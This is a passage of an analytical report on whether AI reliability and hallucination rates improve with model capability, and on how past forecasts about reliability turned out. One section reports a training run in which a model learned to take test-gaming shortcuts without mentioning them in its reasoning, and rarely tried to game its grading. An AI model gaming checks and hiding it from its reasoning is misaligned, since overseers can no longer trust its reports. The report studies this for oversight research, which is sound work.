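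A funder can't use the correlations to estimate how soon a problem will go away. If three models, ordered from least to most capable, make mistakes on 52, 51 and 50 percent of questions, the correlation is perfect even though the error rate has barely fallen. Correlations across chat models also don't separate the effect of scale from the effect of later training, because the companies that can afford the most computing power can probably also afford the most human feedback. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which haven't had this later training. Among these, TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7 percent with capability, so misconceptions probably did decline somewhat with scale.

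Ren and colleagues found that scores on QuALITY and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, correlated highly with capability, but this is no reason to expect scale to solve oversight. Researchers use these tests in oversight experiments because the questions are hard for people to judge. When a model answers more of them correctly, its mistakes don't become any easier for a supervisor to spot. Ren and colleagues also say that the tests fail to separate oversight from general ability.

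The correlations may also change. Ren and colleagues think ANLI measured a distinct weakness in earlier models and only later came to correlate with general ability. The models they tested included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now old, so a funder would need to recalculate the correlations with current models.

Part of the slight improvement in overall reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found over 24 months may just reflect higher accuracy. A third of their reliability score is a Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the actual result. Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores had a correlation of 95.5 percent with their accuracy on a test of general knowledge, compared with 20.1 percent for a purer measure of calibration. If an agent always states its true average success rate as its confidence, its Brier score rises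 from 0.75 to 0.91 when that rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, even though it is no better at telling which tasks will fail. This would raise its overall reliability score by about 0.05.

### Errors that build up in long answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, came closer to testing size alone by comparing models from the same family, which share much of their design. The main comparison used six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. In one experiment the models wrote long factual answers on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. Larger models were more accurate at the beginning of an answer, but their error rate then rose more steeply in relative terms:

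| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | Approximate rate at the end | Rise in percentage points | Average over whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 48% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 41% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 35% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 31% |
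| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 25% |

The larger models still made fewer errors in total because their error rates started much lower. Even at the end of an answer, the 32-billion-parameter model made fewer unsupported claims than the smallest model did at the beginning. The approximate figures in the table are each model's starting rate multiplied by its relative rise. In percentage points, the rise was greatest for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model has the largest relative rise mainly because it starts from such a low rate. Chakrabarti's title is therefore misleading for readers who want to know whether a bigger model will give them fewer false statements, because it usually will.

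Larger models' advantage shrinks over the course of a long answer. The smallest model made 5.7 times as many unsupported claims as the largest at the beginning of the answer, but only 2.6 times as many by the end. A company that tests a model on one-line questions could therefore overestimate how much a larger model would improve its ten-page reports.

Chakrabarti attributes the rise to errors that lead to more errors. A language model writes each word based on everything it has already written, so after inventing a prize for a scientist, it may also invent the award ceremony. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model was still more accurate in both situations. After a supported claim, its chance of making an unsupported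 one was 29 percent, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the chances work out to about 50 percent for the larger model and 80 percent for the smallest.

To test this explanation, Chakrabarti ran a stronger model alongside a weaker one as it wrote. Where their predictions for the next word differed sharply, the program made the weaker model less likely to choose the words with unusually large differences, while keeping the average difference between the models the same. The weaker models then made 35 to 74 percent fewer unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the way a model chooses words contributes to its errors, along with gaps in what it knows. But the method needs a stronger model that is already running, so it can't be used on the best model on the market.

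The same research found a problem with a popular way of detecting hallucinations: asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the meaning of its answers varies. This measure of uncertainty was about 30 percent lower for follow-on errors than for the first error in a series, although there were almost four times as many follow-on errors. By then the model was building on a false answer with high confidence. Chakrabarti concludes that detectors need an outside reference, such as another model or a set of documents. Developing such detectors is verification research, and the results suggest that larger models will still need it.

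The evidence is limited because all the models were fairly small and wrote in English, without tools or a separate reasoning stage. Developers may also have trained each size in a model family somewhat differently. The current leading models could behave differently, especially if they look up facts while writing.

### How often models guess

Leading commercial models differ enormously in how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers the newest of the four models below, and the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, covers the others:

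| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

These figures don't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59 percent of its answers wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

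The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and declined answers combined. Because it leaves out correct answers, it can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent. If its successor answers 80 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, the rate rises to 60 percent.

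Claude Fable 5.2 shows the same effect. It has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79 percent, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must get about 12 percent of all questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21 percent it doesn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. Despite its accuracy, it is nearly as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

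Two models that Artificial Analysis tested in September, using an earlier set of questions, show how much the choice of measure matters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's model answered 50 percent correctly with a hallucination rate of 15 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent correctly with a rate of 51 percent. Leaving aside partly right answers, this works out as follows:

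| Out of 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 19 |
| Declined | 42.5 | 18 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 13% | 23% |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was more than three times the other model's, but the share of errors among the answers users receive was less than twice as high. The two models' net scores were almost the same, at 42 and 43.

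Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, so a model should guess whenever its answer has a more than 50 percent chance of being right. For an airline chatbot, a false promise of a refund may do as much harm as five correct answers do good. Gemini 4 Argon would then score 50 − 5 × 7.5, or 12.5, while GPT-6 Astra would score about −31. If wrong answers do little harm, as when a writer wants ideas to check later, GPT-6 Astra is the better choice because it answers more questions correctly.

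The results give little support to the idea that larger models guess less. When GPT-6 Astra was among the leading models, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. On the current version of the test, a model with 1.7 billion parameters comes third, with a rate of 8 percent. A small model can do well on this measure by declining to answer, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

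Results for Google's models also suggest that training choices matter more than size. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis' general index, but its accuracy on factual questions was 5 percentage points lower. If Google had just built a larger model that knew more, accuracy should have risen. The effort setting may matter too. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and 11 percent at high effort, although the network is the same size at both settings. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, which is hard to reconcile with Argon's 4 percent rate unless Carbon is running at medium effort.

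Models' factual knowledge has improved quickly. The highest accuracy measured by Artificial Analysis rose from 57 percent, when GPT-5.5 was in first place, to 67 percent with Claude Fable 5.1 and now 79 percent with Fable 5.2. The last gain understates the improvement, because in October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Scale may well have contributed, since larger networks can store more facts. If accuracy continues to rise, models will have fewer questions to guess at, and wrong answers will become rarer even if the hallucination rate stays at 50 percent. A funder worried about common factual questions has some reason to expect such a decline in wrong answers. For rare facts, it still matters whether companies train models to say they don't know.

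### Longer tasks and proofs that computers can check

The best evidence that reliability improves with capability comes from long tasks. If an agent has to get 100 steps right and has a 99 percent chance at each one, it will finish only 37 percent of the time. With a 99.9 percent chance at each step, it will finish 90 percent of the time. An agent that starts completing much longer tasks must therefore have become better at avoiding mistakes, or at noticing and correcting them.

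Agents have recently improved a great deal at complex tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests them on complex jobs in software, science and other fields, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Argon completed 57 percent of the tasks, up from about 4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with less output. Artificial Analysis also rates GPT-6.2 Sol as equal to GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, so a user can now buy six attempts for the earlier price of one.

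Some of the progress on long tasks came from engineering. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in long sessions OpenAI's coding agent used to replace earlier work with a summary. The summary could leave out why an attempted repair had failed, and the agent might try the same repair again. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI let the agent keep notes throughout the session and search its earlier work. This is ordinary product development, one of the ways people expect reliability problems to be solved, but it doesn't require a larger model.

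The most striking results are in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day they had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents both versions. The results show that AI can be reliable enough for long chains of exact reasoning.

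But mathematicians can check proofs with software such as Lean, and most other work has no such checker. A model can make a thousand failed attempts at a proof without doing harm if Lean rejects them all. The final result is reliable because of the checker as well as the model, and Lean exists because people spent years developing proof software. No program can do the same for a hospital's discharge letter, by confirming that it is complete, or for a research paper, by confirming that it draws the right conclusion from its data. Success in mathematics therefore supports the belief that AI will become reliable where good checkers exist, and it also strengthens the case for paying people to build more of them.

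Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness that had seemed to be fixed. This is one commentator's judgement and not a measurement, though Mowshowitz adds that most feedback on the model has been negative. Sam Altman has acknowledged that the models need to be nicer to work with and promised to make this a priority in future releases. So OpenAI apparently plans to work on the problem deliberately and doesn't expect greater intelligence to fix it.

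### Shortcuts that disappeared from view

Measured errors can also fall because a model has stopped showing them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that penalised shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

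Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A researcher who counted only the discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, since people who supervise AI need that reasoning to be honest.

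The change came from a training mistake in a single run, not from the model's size. It also doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon is generally dishonest. In Google's tests, the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring when it had the opportunity, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. But the mistake shows how a training method can make a problem look smaller while making it harder to detect. The risk is greatest for the fuzzy tasks that concern oversight researchers, because these tasks have no answer key to reveal what the reasoning leaves out.

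Gemini 4 Argon also has one of the lowest hallucination rates of any model, which is compatible with it taking shortcuts it doesn't mention. An answer key can reveal factual errors regardless of what the model writes about its reasoning, but someone has to inspect the work itself to find an unmentioned shortcut. Google's researchers found these shortcuts by comparing what the model did with what it wrote. A funder who looked only at the falling number of openly discussed shortcuts would have seen no reason to pay for that kind of research.

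## How forecasts about reliability compare with outcomes

A foundation deciding in mid-2023 whether to fund a three-year project on hallucinations had to forecast p, the chance that somebody else would solve the problem by mid-2026 anyway. People have made forecasts like this for years, but few include a date and a result that anyone can check.

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) complains in *You should forecast the future of AI* that people with confident opinions about AI prefer claims nobody can refute. For example, they say that AI can never reason, rather than that it will never beat a person at Go. The answers in AAAI's survey are similarly hard to refute because "soon" has no set deadline.

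### How to score a forecast

A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between a forecast and the result:

score = (probability − result)²

An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better here, but higher scores are better in the version that Rabanser and colleagues use.

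A good Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy, since anyone can score almost 0, the best possible score, by forecasting that the sun will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuous test of AI forecasters, had to change its ranking method for this reason. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that plain Brier scores no longer ranked forecasters fairly once they were answering different questions.

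Counting correct predictions is even less informative. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. The report deliberately predicts unlikely events, so its record could be better than it looks, but without probabilities for each prediction, nobody can tell whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

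It also takes many forecasts to establish that a forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80 percent chance each, when such events happen only 60 percent of the time. There is still a 17 percent chance that at least eight will happen and the forecaster will look well calibrated. With 100 such forecasts, the chance that at least 80 of the events will happen is less than one in 10,000.

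Some forecasters give a range instead of a probability. A 90 percent range should contain the true figure nine times out of ten. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90 percent ranges on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them, although readers could have given a safe answer of "0 to 100". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and among people who thought it was a fad.

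### A contest with one question about robustness

Bensinger's remark that "safety/robustness/etc." had progressed slowly came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started in August 2021. Open Philanthropy paid for it. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first year's results were:

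| Test | What it covers | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | Robustness to small, deliberate changes | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

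The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, and the other two results fell inside but near the edges. If the ranges had been accurate and the questions independent, there would have been only a 5 percent chance of two or more results falling outside. The forecasters were therefore probably overconfident, though Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. They had little reason to try hard, as the average payout was about $20 a question.

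The 50.3 percent result on MATH came out on the day the forecasting question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent. If Steinhardt had set the deadline a day earlier, the forecasters would have overestimated progress on the benchmark instead of underestimating it by 37.6 points.

Robustness was the only one of the four tests to fall short of the forecast, but the result was only slightly lower and within the forecasters' range. If chance alone determined which one of the four fell short, it would be robustness a quarter of the time.

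The test is also narrow. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks. An attacker can typically change each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is too little for most people to notice. The score is the share of pictures that the system still labels correctly. It doesn't show whether a system can handle a reworded refund request or avoid inventing legal precedents.

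Later evidence suggests that progress remained slow after 2022. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) describes robustness to such small changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. It also reports that researchers have shifted their attention to language models, so some of the slow progress since 2022 may reflect a lack of effort on this problem.

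Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) grades the June 2023 forecasts for MATH and MMLU but not the one for robustness. In 2021, forecasters expected a MATH score of 21 percent in 2023 and 52 percent in 2025. The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, already higher than the forecast for 2025.

New forecasts made in the summer of 2022 were generally better. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were well calibrated on the two tests. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. They expected 72.5 percent, but GPT-4 scored about 86 percent.

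Steinhardt also checked whether the reasons behind the forecasts were right. Most of the gain on MMLU came from scaling up, as Steinhardt had predicted, but much of the gain on MATH probably came from training the model on step-by-step solutions. So even for capability, a correct forecast of progress isn't always evidence that scaling caused it.

### Larger reviews that left reliability out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The participants gave these probabilities to what AI actually achieved:

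| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

None of these outcomes measures reliability. QuALITY, which oversight researchers use, comes closest, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on it mostly reflect a model's general ability. The tournament therefore shows that good forecasters underestimated capability, but not what they would have predicted about models inventing facts.

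The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

Individual participants' forecasts were also no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving figures or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a funder could reasonably start with the trend in measured error rates before asking for anyone's opinion.

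Epoch AI, a research institute, helped to review a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most were early in their careers, expected powerful AI soon and were worried about it. On tests related to AI research, they did well:

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
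| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent, which helped some respondents with their forecasts.

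The survey's other six questions covered four of OpenAI's risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and public concern about technology. The forecasters expected revenue of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. None of the survey's questions covered how often models state falsehoods, repeat a success or handle changed inputs. The risk ratings measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so a higher rating means a more capable model, not a less reliable one.

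By 2025, forecasters no longer consistently underestimated capability, and some enthusiasts overestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports in Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the widely read scenario *AI 2027* had implied.

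Forecasters didn't always underestimate AI progress before then either. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would master a list of tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the outcome fell outside their 90 percent range on only one task, the video game Angry Birds, where they had been too optimistic.

### Five times fewer hallucinations

In June 2023, Metaculus opened a question about reliability, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023), which used GPT-4 at its release as the baseline. OpenAI did not release such a product or API by the question's deadline of 30 June 2025.

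An earlier copy of Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* shows a crowd forecast of 80 percent when 47 people had answered. By the end, 65 people had answered and the forecast had fallen to 10 percent. The 80 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.64, and the 10 percent forecast has a score of 0.01. A funder planning a project in 2023 would have had only the early forecasts.

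Metaculus also scores the crowd over the whole life of a question. If q is the probability that the crowd gives to what actually happens, then

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

A crowd that forecasts 50 percent throughout scores 0, and one that is always certain and right scores 100. This crowd averaged −85.7, which corresponds to a q of about 0.28. Someone who forecast a 72 percent chance of "yes" for the entire two years would have scored about the same. The crowd still did better than its typical member.

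This is the clearest case of a group being too optimistic about reliability. But five times fewer is a demanding threshold, since a threefold improvement would also have counted as a failure. The timing was also unlucky, because GPT-5, which Kalai and colleagues say has significantly fewer hallucinations, came out in August 2025, about five weeks after the deadline.

### Predictions from the industry

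In the same month, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, offered to bet $25,000 against it. The exchange appears in *AI gets accurate*, an article by the news executive Gordon Crovitz. Marcus reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to include a model that still makes mistakes 20 percent of the time.

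Taken literally, the prediction was wrong, even if "by 2025" means the end of that year. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues still described hallucinations as "stubbornly hard to fully solve". Suleyman's reported definition is more lenient, and whether the prediction held under it depends on the questions asked. The small GPT-5 model that OpenAI tested got 26 percent of short factual questions wrong, which is above the definition's 20 percent limit. But those questions are unusually hard, and the same model may well have stayed under the limit on everyday chatbot questions.

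Sam Altman made a vaguer promise in New Delhi, also in June 2023. When a professor asked about hallucinated recipes, Altman said OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*). That would be between December 2024 and June 2025.

Altman's claim is hard to score because he didn't say how to measure "much better". On a lenient reading he was partly right, though OpenAI's own figures suggest the improvement came a little later than he predicted. The company's o4-mini, released in April 2025, got 75 percent of the short factual questions wrong, and the large improvement came with GPT-5 that August.

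But Altman also said that by then "we won't still talk about these", and that was wrong, because people certainly still do. Three months after the later deadline, OpenAI published a paper on why models hallucinate. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (August 2026) reported that a betting site's AI-written news timelines were full of hallucinations, including references to news stories that don't exist, though one careless product isn't evidence about the best models.

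Raza Habib, cofounder of the London startup Humanloop, gave a shorter deadline. Fortune reported that at a conference in April 2024 he called hallucinations solvable and, when asked how long it would take, answered "Within a year." If he meant solved in practice, his forecast had proved wrong by April 2025.

Habib's reasoning has held up better than his predicted date. He argued that models are well calibrated until developers train them on human preferences, which undoes that calibration. He said the information about a model's uncertainty is "kind of there already" and developers need to find a way to preserve it. Kalai and colleagues agree that models are well calibrated after pretraining, and some companies have since trained models to decline far more questions. Habib also said AI could be useful without solving hallucinations, since people are used to designing products that tolerate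 faults.

Crovitz also predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. The argument was that AI companies want to sell to businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information, which is a market-based version of the belief that reliability problems will be solved anyway. But the prediction could hardly fail, because almost any improvement would count as beginning to stop.

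| Prediction | Deadline | Judged by its own terms |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated" | 2025 | Wrong in ordinary language, unclear if 20 percent errors are allowed |
| Altman: "much, much better place" | December 2024 to June 2025 | Roughly right but slightly early, with no agreed measure |
| Altman: "we won't still talk about these" | The same | Wrong |
| Habib: solvable "within a year" | April 2025 | Wrong on the date, though the diagnosis holds up |
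| Crovitz: models "begin to stop" | End of 2024 | Too weak to fail |

One or two predictions each can't show whether these people are well calibrated, particularly since none of them gave a probability. Suleyman may privately have thought his prediction had a 60 percent chance of coming true.

### Scoring the sceptics

In September 2023, Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would continue to hallucinate "if it's just a bigger version trained on more data", and said the same of GPT-6. GZERO Media's *Is it possible to create artificial intelligence that doesn't lie?* (2023) quotes the prediction. Tests by OpenAI and Artificial Analysis show that both models hallucinate.

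Marcus deserves credit for this, but his prediction was easy to get right because a single invented fact would have confirmed it, just as almost any improvement would have confirmed Crovitz's. Marcus's prediction was also about "just a bigger version". OpenAI changed how it trained these models as well as their size, so neither fit that description, and the claim about scale alone remains untested.

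Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct, and writes in the same post that agents didn't turn out to be reliable. Jessica Taylor, who grades other people's forecasts every year, independently judged one of his predictions correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. Marcus had predicted that no single system would complete more than four tasks from a list he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. He graded most of the others himself. Several of the predictions also follow from the same view, that progress would be slower than enthusiasts expected, so they would tend to come true together.

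Later progress has overturned several other sceptical claims:

- When Steinhardt's group released MATH in 2021, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Models solved half of them the following year.
- Superforecasters gave only a 2.3 percent chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved in 2025.
- In 2023, Taylor expected models to keep failing at word puzzles that are easy for people, such as writing 20 words with exact patterns of repetition. Taylor later marked this as false and credited models that reason before answering.
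- The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that when a model's text happens to be correct, "that is by chance". If this means that correct answers should be no more common than luck would make them, it is plainly false of a model that gets 79 percent of difficult factual questions right.

Taylor's word puzzles are the only item on this list that comes close to measuring reliability, because they test whether a model can follow exact instructions. The others are mainly about capability.

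Bender's better-known claim, that hallucination "isn't fixable", has no deadline, so nobody can prove it wrong by a particular date. Bender also expected the errors that remained as models improved to be the ones readers find hardest to notice. That fits Chakrabarti's finding that models are more confident about errors that build on earlier ones.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and said that if this continued, progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. Scores then rose much faster than almost anyone expected. But the model that broke the record in 2022 had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text, and the one that broke it in 2023 had been trained on step-by-step solutions. The sceptics who expected slow progress were wrong, though the doubt that scale alone would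 be enough may have been right.

### Which way the errors went

Forecasts of AI capability made in 2021 and 2022 were mostly too low, especially those from generalist forecasters. For 2025, informed forecasters were close on average and made errors in both directions, while people who attracted attention with bold predictions mostly predicted too much progress. Taylor warns that this last result is partly a selection effect, because people who expect little to happen seldom announce it.

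The five dated forecasts about reliability that failed were all too optimistic: the robustness forecast in Steinhardt's contest, the early Metaculus crowd forecast, Suleyman's forecast, Habib's forecast and Altman's second remark. If errors in each direction were equally likely, five independent forecasts would all be too optimistic 3 percent of the time. But these five are far from independent, because four concern hallucinations over roughly the same two years. If those four count as one, the probability rises to 25 percent.

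Selection bias affects these forecasts too, because a chief executive's promise to end hallucinations is more likely to make the news than a researcher's private expectation of a 30 percent improvement. Nobody seems to have published a set of cautious numerical forecasts about reliability that could have turned out too low. The record is therefore enough reason to distrust confident short deadlines for ending hallucinations, but it doesn't show that people generally overestimate progress on reliability, and it is even weaker evidence that the problem will last.

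A forecast that gets the date wrong may still prove right eventually. The State of AI Report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It graded that prediction a miss a year later, but the prediction came true after that. But timing can be decisive for a funder. A foundation that refused the three-year project in 2023 because it believed Suleyman would have found hallucinations still common in 2026, when the project's results would have been ready.

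### Forecasts that are still open

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, copied a question about hallucinations from Carlini's survey as *SOTA AI systems still regularly "hallucinate" incorrect solutions to problems*. A larger Manifold market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, has attracted about 250 people.

| Date to check | Forecast | Chance given |
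|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Leading AI systems still regularly hallucinate (Manifold) | 61% |
| Start of 2028 | AI completes two-week tasks half the time (Ryan Greenblatt) | Central estimate |
| End of 2028 | Hallucinations are a fixed problem (Manifold) | 40% |
| End of 2028 | AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager (the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel) | About 50% |
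| 1 January 2030 | Leading AI systems still regularly hallucinate (Manifold) | 42% |

The forecasts by Greenblatt and Patel come from Taylor's collection. Patel's doesn't mention reliability but is a useful test of it, because the AI would have to find every receipt, chase missing invoices by email and file a correct form. Greenblatt's could come true even if agents aren't dependable, because the agent can fail half the time. The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, but the AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute highlights are about artificial general intelligence, spending and jobs.

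Prices on Manifold can move quickly. Another copy of the page for the larger market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, showed a price of 45 percent. Its companion, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, had about 700 participants and stood at 8 percent near its deadline. Carlini's version had only six participants, so its figures are weak evidence of wider opinion.

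The wording will also make the outcome hard to judge. "Fixed" isn't tied to an error rate. Carlini's question counts only inventions completely detached from reality, such as a citation to a book that doesn't exist, and excludes ordinary mistakes. A confidently stated wrong birthday might not count, although Artificial Analysis would mark it as a hallucination. "Regularly" means often enough that "it matters", and that threshold differs between users such as novelists and hospitals.

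Carlini plans to use good tests, if they exist, to decide whether hallucination is still a problem, and otherwise to rely mainly on whether researchers as a whole believe it is. Researchers can badly misjudge what their field believes, as they did about scaling when Michael and colleagues surveyed them in 2022.
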